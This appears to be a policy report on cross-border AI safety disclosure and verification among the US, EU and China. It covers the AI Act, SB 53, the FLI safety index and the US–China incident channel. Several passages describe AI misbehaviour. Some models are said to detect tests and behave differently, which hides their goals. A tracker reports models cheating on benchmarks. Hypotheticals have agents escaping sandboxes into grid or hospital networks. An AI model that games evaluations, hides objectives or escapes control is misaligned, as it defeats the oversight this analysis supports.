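Ordinary commercial secrecy is easier to deal with than export control, because the law can already protect secrets from competitors while letting regulators read them. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, and allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. An agreement with an American federal regulator is easy to imagine, but one with the CAC would face the objection that American officials raised about DeepSeek, that the Chinese state has wide access to information held in China.

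Trade secrets limit what companies publish and what regulators pass on, but they don't prevent a company from reporting to each regulator directly. An incident notice can usually leave trade secrets out. If a model breaks into a hospital's network, the regulator needs to know what happened, when, and whether it could happen again, and the company can report this without revealing how it trained the model.

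### Rules with different purposes

Even if all the documents could legally cross borders, the governments want them for different reasons. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank whose supporters for the project included Amazon and Microsoft, lists six aims of AI policy:

- preventing harm;
- protecting fundamental rights;
- promoting innovation;
- supporting domestic industry;
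- managing effects on jobs and society;
- defending national security and digital sovereignty.

CERRE finds all six in every jurisdiction it studied, but in a different order. China combines strong state control with companies that serve the state's aims. CERRE thinks Washington has moved closer to that model since 2025, mainly to win its race with China. The EU relies on regulation, and its AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety.

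These aims conflict most over what people say and believe. China's content tests are the clearest example, but the Code's category of harmful manipulation could also create conflict. A European official might use a report on manipulation to protect an election, while a Chinese official might use one to identify models that spread criticism of the Party.

A narrower list could avoid most of this conflict by leaving out manipulation, as the American state laws do, and covering only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and loss of control. New evidence suggests that Beijing takes the risks from such weapons and cyberattacks seriously. Its October draft would ban the export of some AI tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The commerce ministry said it feared that non-state groups might obtain such technologies,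 and a similar worry about cyber capabilities led to the American order against Anthropic. The draft's biomedical entries include "gain-of-function" techniques, which can make a pathogen more dangerous.

But a government may want a dangerous capability for itself even if it fears others having it. This is most obvious with cyberattacks. If a report showed that a Chinese model could find unknown flaws in power-grid software, Washington would learn about both a risk and a possible Chinese weapon. Beijing would have the same interest in a report on an American model. Both governments would probably want to keep the detailed results secret.

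Biological weapons are less difficult in principle, since the United States and China have both joined the treaty that bans them. The details of a test could still help someone make a weapon, so authorities might share only which danger level a model had reached and what safeguards the company had added. Loss of control is the most promising subject, because neither country gains when its own model escapes. A government might still be embarrassed to admit an escape, and explaining how it happened could reveal a useful cyber technique, although the first notice could leave that technique out.

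Washington's main objection to international rules has been that they might cause the United States to lose its lead. Like Beijing's objections to Amodei's plan, this objection applies much more to limits on training or release than to disclosure, unless an authority has to approve a report before launch.

Some Europeans would see a narrow list that left out fundamental rights as the lowest common denominator. The EU could keep its wider duties for models on its own market and treat the narrow list as a shared minimum. Because their purposes differ, the three jurisdictions could not then share a single full model report, but they could still share a section on severe risks and a form for reporting incidents.

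### Washington's quarrel with Brussels

The dispute between the United States and the EU predates the Code and mostly concerns other laws. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including Mistral AI, which has signed the Code.

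The US government also objected to the Code itself. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the European Commission and several European governments to argue against adopting the draft Code as it stood. The Commission published the final version in July anyway. The letter shows that the administration didn't regard the Code as a purely technical matter, but it predates the final text, the incidents of 2026 and Washington's own decision to restrict a model on security grounds.

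The companies' behaviour is the best evidence that this obstacle can be overcome. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the full Code after their government objected to it. A trade dispute over online platforms or digital taxes doesn't make it harder for them to use the same safety framework in California and Europe.

It does make cooperation between the authorities harder. Mutual recognition would require the US government to accept the AI Office as a competent partner, and the administration could see that as approval of European regulation. The threat of retaliation might also discourage the Commission from fining an American developer or demanding its weights. The EU also needs its trade agreement with the United States to hold. That agreement had received final approval by early July 2026, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce bureau.

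CERRE recommends that the EU form a "credible countermodel" with middle powers instead of copying the American or Chinese approach. That might give the EU more bargaining power, but a group that presented itself as an alternative to Washington could make the US less likely to take part. A neutral form for reporting serious incidents would be easier for the US administration to accept, especially if it didn't mention the Code. Companies could send the form to American and European authorities separately, without either side having to endorse the other's rules.

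## Could anyone check that the disclosures are true?

Regulators could check some of what developers tell them. A tester with enough access can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability, but nobody yet has a reliable way to rule out hidden goals. Outsiders often can't even tell whether customers are using the same model that the developer tested.

Suppose a developer states in its model report that it asked its new model 300 times for help making a nerve agent, and that the model refused every time. To check this, a regulator would have to identify the exact model, get enough access to it, repeat the test under the same conditions, and confirm that customers are using the same model.

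### The model behind the name

A regulator can learn little from a model's name. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, explain that a request to a hosted model goes to several separate parts, including the weights, hidden instructions, misuse filters, software and hardware. The provider can change any of these without changing the name. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still held. In the nerve-agent example, a company could loosen its filters after launch without changing the weights, and the 300 refusals might no longer show how the system responds.

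Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether a more precise identifier would help. OpenAI sends a code called a system fingerprint with each answer from some of its models. The code is supposed to identify the configuration that produced the answer. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the researchers sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. Four of the names included a date and were supposed to refer to a fixed version. The number of different fingerprints per name ranged from 37 to 223. For every name, the most common fingerprint came with fewer than one in five answers.

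The study shows that a regulator couldn't have used the code, or even a dated model name, to establish which system had passed a test. It doesn't show that the models' behaviour changed dozens of times, because OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, and a move to different hardware might change the code without affecting the answers. The study also covered only one provider's older models, and OpenAI is phasing the code out.

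A regulator could identify an open-weight model, such as one published by DeepSeek or Moonshot, more easily than a closed American one. Anyone with the files can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the contents do, and compare it with the one in the model report. But the hash identifies only the weights. The developer's own chatbot may add filters, and another company hosting the model may compress or modify it.

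### What a test can prove

How much a tester can learn depends on access. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) distinguishes between testers who can only ask a model questions, those who can also read the developer's documents, and those who can examine some or all of the model's internal workings. Asking questions is enough to show that a model can do something, such as write a working cyberattack, because one success proves it.

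Showing that a model won't do something is much harder. A model that helped with one nerve-agent request in a hundred would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 in a test, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The developer could reduce this uncertainty by asking more questions, but only if they resembled the ones real attackers would ask.

More questions won't help if the model recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues found that some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides a goal during a test gives the same answers as one that never had the goal. They conclude that behavioural tests alone, however well designed, can't verify that a model has no hidden objectives.

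Examining a model's internal activity might help. The paper cites an experiment in which simple classifiers, called linear probes, caught 95–99% of a model's deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in a thousand were deceptive, about ten of every eleven flags would be false alarms. The probes also required access to the model's internals, which independent testers don't normally get.

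Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot to find out how far such methods can go. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It would then supply three kinds of evidence:

- a probe that detects when a request concerns such weapons;
- an experiment showing which internal components produce the refusal;
- a comparison showing that these features appeared during safety training.

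An outside tester would try to reproduce all three inside a secure part of a computer that keeps the weights secret. The tester would use pass marks fixed in advance and publish the result even if the attempt failed. The authors think the simpler parts could work today on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they don't think the full set could work today on frontier models. They also accept that a probe could give the same result every time and still measure the wrong thing.

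Their criticism of existing laws is less convincing. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other documents and judged that each one assumes, for at least some claims, more evidence than independent testers can supply. They think better access could partly fix this for Article 55 of the AI Act, the Code and China's Interim Measures, but they rate SB 53 worse. The SB 53 rating seems harsh, because they list the same kinds of evidence for it as for Article 55, and California asks developers to assess and disclose risks without requiring proof that hidden goals are absent. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text and wrongly describe SB 53 as having no civil penalties. But their argument about models that hide their behaviour doesn't depend on these ratings.

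### Is the model on sale the one that passed?

Ristea and Mavroudis describe two ways to check that a company hasn't changed a model since its test. The stronger method is attestation. The provider runs the model in a secure part of the hardware, which records a code for the weights and settings when the model starts. The hardware then signs each answer with a key tied to that record. If the AI Office had tested the model, it could later check whether the answers customers received were tied to the same record, without seeing the weights.

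Attestation could ease the export-control problem, because the weights of Model B, the hypothetical Chinese model, could stay in China while European officials tested it remotely. But the AI Office would have to trust whoever set up the hardware, and the method gives no protection if the provider controls the whole attestation system. Providers would also have to build key-management systems that don't yet exist for AI. Even a harmless software update would change the record, so regulators would need rules on which changes require a new test.

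The other method works without the provider's help. A tester asks the model questions, stores the pattern of answers, and repeats the questions later to see whether the pattern has changed. This gives only a probability that the model has changed, and a provider that recognises the questions could tune a new version to answer them as the old one did. To make this harder, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some questions and keeping the others secret. If only the answers to the secret questions changed, the tester would suspect that the provider had adapted to the public ones. The European Commission's power to make a provider switch off logging would also help, because the provider couldn't then learn the questions from its records.

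### How companies have scored so far

The best-known comparison of developers' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers five American companies, three Chinese ones and France's Mistral. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gathered public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators that each expert could weight as they liked. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. The table shows the overall results and the three areas most relevant to disclosure.

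| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
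| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, although xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The Code is only one of the index's 37 indicators, so the index doesn't measure compliance with it. Mistral signed the whole Code and came last, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. Mistral's score doesn't prove that it has broken its commitments, because the experts relied mainly on public evidence and signatories give their fullest reports to the AI Office in confidence.

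The scores also partly reflect companies' willingness to cooperate, because answering the institute's survey is itself an indicator. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer it, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and they hold the bottom four places. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, which relies on open releases. Outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

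For the previous edition, in December 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared companies' public frameworks with measures from the Code's safety chapter, without scoring them. The Code calls for signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company's risk management works, with support from internal audit. Meta's and xAI's frameworks didn't mention an audit function. The institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, and the 2026 edition still reports none.

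The American companies have since updated their frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute still finds that some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. It wants Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. The Code already requires measurable tiers, so signatories' public frameworks may not meet this requirement.

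Rating published documents doesn't show whether they are true. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns that frontier companies are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. Outside tests of the models give more direct evidence. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker that runs 17 benchmarks on models from several countries. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. Two of Google's newer models did best on a test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions.

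Gray Swan was able to compare Chinese and American companies' models without any agreement between the two governments. But its results can't show whether a developer reported its own tests honestly or has a more dangerous, unreleased model.

### Who checks

| Who checks | What they can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Full reports and, on demand, weights, code and internal systems | A small evaluation team |
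| California and New York officials | Published documents and incident reports; in California, also confidential summaries on internal use | Mostly the companies' own accounts |
| Private auditors and evaluators | Usually whatever the company allows | The company can limit or end voluntary access |
| American and British testing centres | Models that companies submit, some before release | No general power to demand a model |
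| Chinese assessors | Filing documents and the public service | Tests deal mainly with content |

The AI Office has the strongest formal powers over frontier safety. Its evaluation unit could use them to test a few important claims thoroughly, but could hardly repeat every evaluation in every model report. US state officials can more easily check whether a company has published the right documents than whether they are true.

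Private evaluators and government testing centres have more practical experience. Britain's AI Security Institute examined more than 30 frontier models in 2024 and 2025, according to Seth and Sankarapu. It mostly tested their behaviour but had some internal access to a subset. METR also relies mainly on behavioural tests, under confidentiality agreements with developers. Embedded evaluators could see more of a company's daily work, and thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has now announced at least some form of them. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which would make outside checks harder for companies to avoid.

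Chinese companies have a strong reason to cooperate with assessors, because the CAC can stop a chatbot from launching. But when a chatbot passes the CAC's content tests, officials learn little about the risk of biological weapons or loss of control.

### Could one authority trust another's result?

Authorities could trust each other's reports of failures more easily than reports that a model is safe. If a Chinese laboratory found a prompt that made an American model write a working cyberattack, American officials could run the prompt themselves. If the same laboratory reported that a Chinese model was safe, they would need to know how hard it had looked for problems. This suggests that governments should start by sharing failures that others can reproduce, and accept each other's safety findings only later.

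A shared test protocol would have to define the system precisely, including its filters, tools and hidden instructions as well as its weights. It would also have to set the number of attempts testers make to get past the model's safeguards. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 14% after 15 attempts and 63% after 100. One laboratory could therefore call the model fairly secure while another called it unsafe, even if both measured correctly.

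The testers would also need similar skills, time and computing power. A novice might spend an afternoon failing to get instructions for a weapon that a specialist would get within an hour. The protocol should define what counts as a dangerous answer and which later changes to the model would make the result out of date. Testers would have to keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't train models to pass. Governments might therefore share the method and scoring rules but write their own questions.

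Even a perfect protocol wouldn't make the testers independent. Seth and Sankarapu note that the main outside evaluators are largely American and British, and Beijing would have good reason to doubt a system in which only those evaluators could approve a Chinese model. A Chinese institute and a Western one could run the same test on the same open-weight model and compare results. If the results matched, each institute would have some reason to trust the other's work on models it couldn't examine itself.

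### What an unchecked promise is worth

A disclosure has some value even if nobody can verify it, because a company takes on some risk whenever it makes a specific statement. If a large developer's published framework promised to test every model for cyberattack capabilities and an internal email later showed that it had skipped the test, California's attorney general could sue under SB 53 without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

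Publication also lets outsiders notice when a company changes its mind. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped published pledges to pause unilaterally if certain red lines were approached. These changes also show how weak such pledges are, because a company can often rewrite an inconvenient promise before breaking it.

Company reports may be most useful to employees, because a worker who knows that a model failed a test can compare the result with the report and tell the authorities exactly where they differ. This only works if speaking up is reasonably safe. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but company culture matters too. The institute considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

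Vague promises are much less useful. xAI's framework of August 2025 stated that the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A promise with such a broad exception is hard to break. Confidential reports have a different weakness, because journalists and most employees can't compare them with what the company does.

Each of these ways of holding a company to its word is weaker in China. Courts and news organisations answer to the Communist Party, so a journalist or employee who exposed a leading developer's false safety claim would depend on officials tolerating it. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its policy requires it to notify a regulator if a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The public would learn of such a notice only if the regulator or the company revealed it. The Chinese government can punish a company that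 lies to it, but outsiders can't easily force the government to act or find out why it didn't.

Foreign researchers can make up for some of this by testing openly available Chinese models, and the Commission can fine companies that mislead it about models sold in Europe. Neither helps much with a model a company uses only inside China, or with an incident it never reports abroad.

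## What have international AI agreements achieved so far?

International agreements have led some companies to publish safety documents and some governments to test models together. None of them requires developers in the United States, China and the EU to disclose the same things, or penalizes a company that discloses nothing. The newest arrangement, a channel through which the United States and China would warn each other of serious AI incidents, doesn't apply to companies.

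| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they must disclose | What they have disclosed | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | A public safety framework | Frameworks from 12 companies, none of them Chinese | No penalty |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | Answers to a questionnaire | 20 public reports in the first round | No penalty |
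| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU, without China | Nothing | Methods and results of some joint tests | Nothing to enforce |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | UN member states, with 40 experts on the panel | Nothing | No company reports | Nothing to enforce |
| WDTA security standards | Developers that choose to use them | Nothing | No central record | Nothing to enforce |
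| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Serious incidents, not yet defined | No publicly known alerts | Not stated |

### Promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them, though MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The signatories promised to set out the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

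The deadline probably had some effect, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks around the time of the Paris summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul. The deadline had no visible effect on the three Chinese signatories, and the pledges Chinese companies have made at home don't require them to publish a framework.

A company that breaks these commitments risks only embarrassment. The commitments include no procedure for dealing with companies that weaken their pledges, as several American companies have done.

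Even if companies complied fully, foreign regulators would not get enough information. Companies can leave sensitive details out of their published frameworks and share them with trusted parties, such as their home governments. Zhipu could therefore report a dangerous test result to the Chinese government, and OpenAI could report one to the US government, without either government having to pass the information on.

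### A common questionnaire

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework for companies to explain how they follow the code. Companies answer questions about how they evaluate risks, protect their models, handle incidents and mark AI-made content, and the OECD publishes the answers online.

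Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and several Japanese companies such as NTT and Fujitsu. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not report. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

The answers describe a company's general practice. A developer might write that it tests its models for biological risks before release, but readers wouldn't learn how any particular model performed. Under the Code, the developer must give the AI Office the results for each systemic-risk model. The OECD doesn't verify the answers, so a false one could stay on the website until a journalist or an employee exposed it.

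Still, this is the closest thing the United States and Europe have to a shared disclosure form. All participants get the same questions, so researchers can compare their answers more easily than they can compare safety frameworks, which each company organises in its own way. The five largest American participants have also signed the Code, so they are evidently willing to fill in both a public form and a confidential one. Governments could add questions about individual models, but companies might then stop volunteering.

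### Testing models together

Government testing institutes formed an international network after the Seoul summit and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", which the American institute had removed from its own name earlier that year.

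The network has no power over developers and doesn't collect their reports. It has mainly given the institutes experience in running the same test in several places. For the first joint exercise, they chose Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that each institute could download without asking for special access. Later exercises covered models working in different languages and AI agents. When two institutes run the same test, they can find out which differences in method change the score, which helps show whether one authority could trust another's results.

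China isn't a member of the network, although it now has a counterpart institute, CnAISDA. Its absence limits what the network can achieve for a common regime, because American and European officials may end up with compatible methods that no Chinese assessor has tried or had any say in. A Chinese institute could still repeat the tests on open-weight models without joining.

### Where China has a seat

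China belongs to the United Nations, whose General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The dialogue's first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research on the risks and benefits of AI for governments. It can't demand documents from a company or inspect a model, so it relies mostly on what developers and researchers have already made public. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

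American and Chinese companies have cooperated more easily on technical standards. The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA), a non-governmental organisation based in Geneva, published standards for the security of language models in 2024. Companies including Ant Group and Tencent from China and Microsoft and Google from the United States helped draft or review them. The standard for testing models sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model, from someone trying prompts at random to someone who can examine its internal workings.

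Engineers at rival companies could agree on this because they all want to keep attackers out of their products. The standards don't require developers to disclose their models' results, and no regulator has to accept those results. The standards would matter more if TC260 or a European standards body adopted part of them, because developers would then use the same method for official purposes in both places.

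### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were badly matched and announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people rather than AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but official AI talks didn't resume. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap of more than two years remarkable given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents had occurred. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

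The gap began to close when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House hadn't formally announced it yet, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

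Chinese experts had modest hopes for the dialogue. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, one Tsinghua researcher considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She would start with exchanges on how to evaluate models, joint or parallel exercises on AI emergencies, shared terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. She worries that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

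The incident channel between the United States and China came out of trade talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September to discuss tariffs, and also talked about AI (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). At the end of Xi's subsequent state visit to Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November.

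The US government set limits on the agreement almost immediately. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), gave the fullest account of what the dialogue might do. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Exchanging test methods would resemble what MacCarthy and Schonander proposed in July, and neither country would have to reveal a particular model's results.

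Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes this as a significant change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. But Trump didn't say what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply.

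### How the two governments describe the same talks

The September statements agree on the basics, but the November accounts have much less in common.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose, as announced in September | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
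| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Work expected in November | Testing before release, human judgment | No specific topics listed |
| Result of Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails"; people involved in military decisions | Communication and coordination against safety risks; AI always under human control |
| Form of the Shenzhen account | Remarks by Trump and Bessent | Official readout the same day |

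The name partly reflects Trump's taste. The White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese release, reproduced in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference would matter if officials ever wrote down what the channel covers. Someone could argue that the American wording doesn't cover a fairly ordinary AI agent that hacks into a hospital, because the agent isn't superintelligent. The White House seems to use the term for advanced AI in general, but it hasn't published a definition.

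The military commitment is less clear. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed people "should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Reports of the Chinese readout contain only Xi's more general call for AI to stay under human control, which he had also made in July. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

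Beijing also published its account first. As of 20 November, the White House had still not released a readout of the Shenzhen meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, so the American account consists largely of what two officials told journalists. Neither side has publicly described a session in which experts compared tests, or said that the channel is working. The November exchange may have been only a few minutes of conversation between the presidents, or officials may have met without announcing it.

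### What would happen after an alert?

Suppose an agent built by a Chinese company escapes its test environment and gets into an American electricity company's computers, and the Chinese government finds out before the Americans do. Would China have to use the channel?

The answer depends on what counts as an incident, which neither government has defined. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash. Bessent spoke of each government reporting serious incidents involving its own models. The escaped agent would probably qualify if it did real damage. It is less clear whether Beijing would have to report an attack on a bank by an American criminal who used a downloaded Chinese open-weight model, and Chinese officials might never hear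 of it. Bessent complained in November about cyberattacks using "dangerous" Chinese models.

Nobody has said who would answer a call on the channel either. The Treasury and He Lifeng's economic team negotiated it, but their staff are unlikely to know how an AI agent escapes a sandbox. The American testing centre and China's CAC know more about AI, although the CAC's expertise is mostly in content. The two countries' armed forces are preparing a separate memorandum on crisis communication, so officials would also have to decide which line to use if an agent entered a military network.

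EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in either government's public statements about what a government should do when it receives an alert. Washington might want technical details so that the electricity company could shut the agent out, but Beijing might prefer to keep them secret. If Washington responded with sanctions on the developer, Beijing might not send the next alert.

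Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, sees the channel as a step in the right direction because it could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Even a first message containing little more than "this is our model and we didn't order it" could be very valuable, though the Americans would still have to decide whether to believe it. LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

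A channel also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Other disputes between the US and China could disrupt the AI channel in the same way. Their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it, and China has threatened countermeasures over the chip controls announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Because the AI talks grew out of the trade talks, a breakdown in one could easily stop the other.

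### Why an alert can't replace a company's report

The channel connects two governments, and each can only pass on what it knows. In the example, the Chinese company would discover the escape first. If all the damage was in the United States, the company might have no duty to tell the CAC. If it told no one, the Chinese government would have no information to pass on.

The same thing could happen in the other direction. If an AI agent from a Californian company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and nobody was hurt, the company might not have to report it even to the state, let alone the federal government. Some companies would tell federal officials voluntarily. Others might worry about a lawsuit or how the Chinese government would use the information.

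A legal duty to disclose fills this gap by specifying what a company must report, to whom and by when, and by letting the authorities penalize companies that don't report. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, an official at the Commerce Department who might otherwise learn of an incident from the press would receive a report and could then decide whether to warn the Chinese government.

The two also serve different purposes. Governments would use the channel after something had gone wrong, mainly to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Safety frameworks and model reports are supposed to show the danger while there is still time to delay a launch or improve a safeguard. A government that received an alert about an escaped agent wouldn't learn from it whether the developer had tested for escapes or was running a more capable model internally.

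But a duty on companies doesn't replace a government channel either, as the Medicare case showed. A government channel can get the warning to the country that was harmed only if that country is part of it, so the US–China channel would not have helped Australia.

### The EU and the G20 in Miami

The EU takes part in the Hiroshima process and the network of institutes, and it signed the Seoul Declaration, but it has no part in the talks between Washington and Beijing. At his press conference after Shenzhen, Trump portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players in AI, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The published terms don't mention other countries, so an alert about a model with millions of European users wouldn't have to reach the AI Office.

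The EU is still better placed than the United States or China in one respect. If an American model caused an incident covered by the AI Act, the EU might receive a detailed report while the US government still depended on the company to share information voluntarily. The EU could then offer the US government information it lacks. It has much less to offer China, at least while few of the largest Chinese developers do much business in Europe or sign the Code.

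The EU, a full member of the G20, will join the United States and China at the group's summit on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026) lists deregulation, energy security and new technologies as the main themes. aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump says Xi will attend, which would be their fourth meeting of the year.

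A G20 agreement on AI disclosure seems unlikely, because the United States holds the chair and has asked the group not to govern AI. The US and Chinese presidents could define what counts as an incident and decide who will staff the channel at their own meeting, but they also have to settle the tariff cuts and the January deadline for the trade truce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks any grand bargain on AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He expects cooperation to begin, if it does, with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

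## What do shared rules in other fields show?

Governments have linked their rules in fields as sensitive as company audits and nuclear accidents, sometimes with both the United States and China taking part. Each arrangement below benefited from something that frontier AI still largely lacks: a settled way of measuring, a market that companies needed to keep, experienced inspection agencies, or a disaster that alarmed all the governments involved at once.

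| Field | What governments share | Time to agree | What pushed them | How it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | US inspectors check audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong | More than ten years | Threat of a US trading ban | Access continues, with growing American suspicion |
| Accounting | The US accepts foreign companies' accounts under international standards | About five years | Duplicate work for companies listed abroad | In force since 2008 |
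| Medicines | The EU and US rely on each other's factory inspections | 21 years from the first agreement to full EU coverage for human medicines | Too many factories to inspect twice | Still expanding |
| Personal data | The EU lets data flow freely to certified US companies | Three attempts since 2000 | Transatlantic trade | The EU's top court struck down two versions; the third is under appeal |
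| Nuclear accidents | States warn each other of accidents that could cross borders | Five months | Chernobyl | In force since October 1986 |

### Inspecting auditors in China

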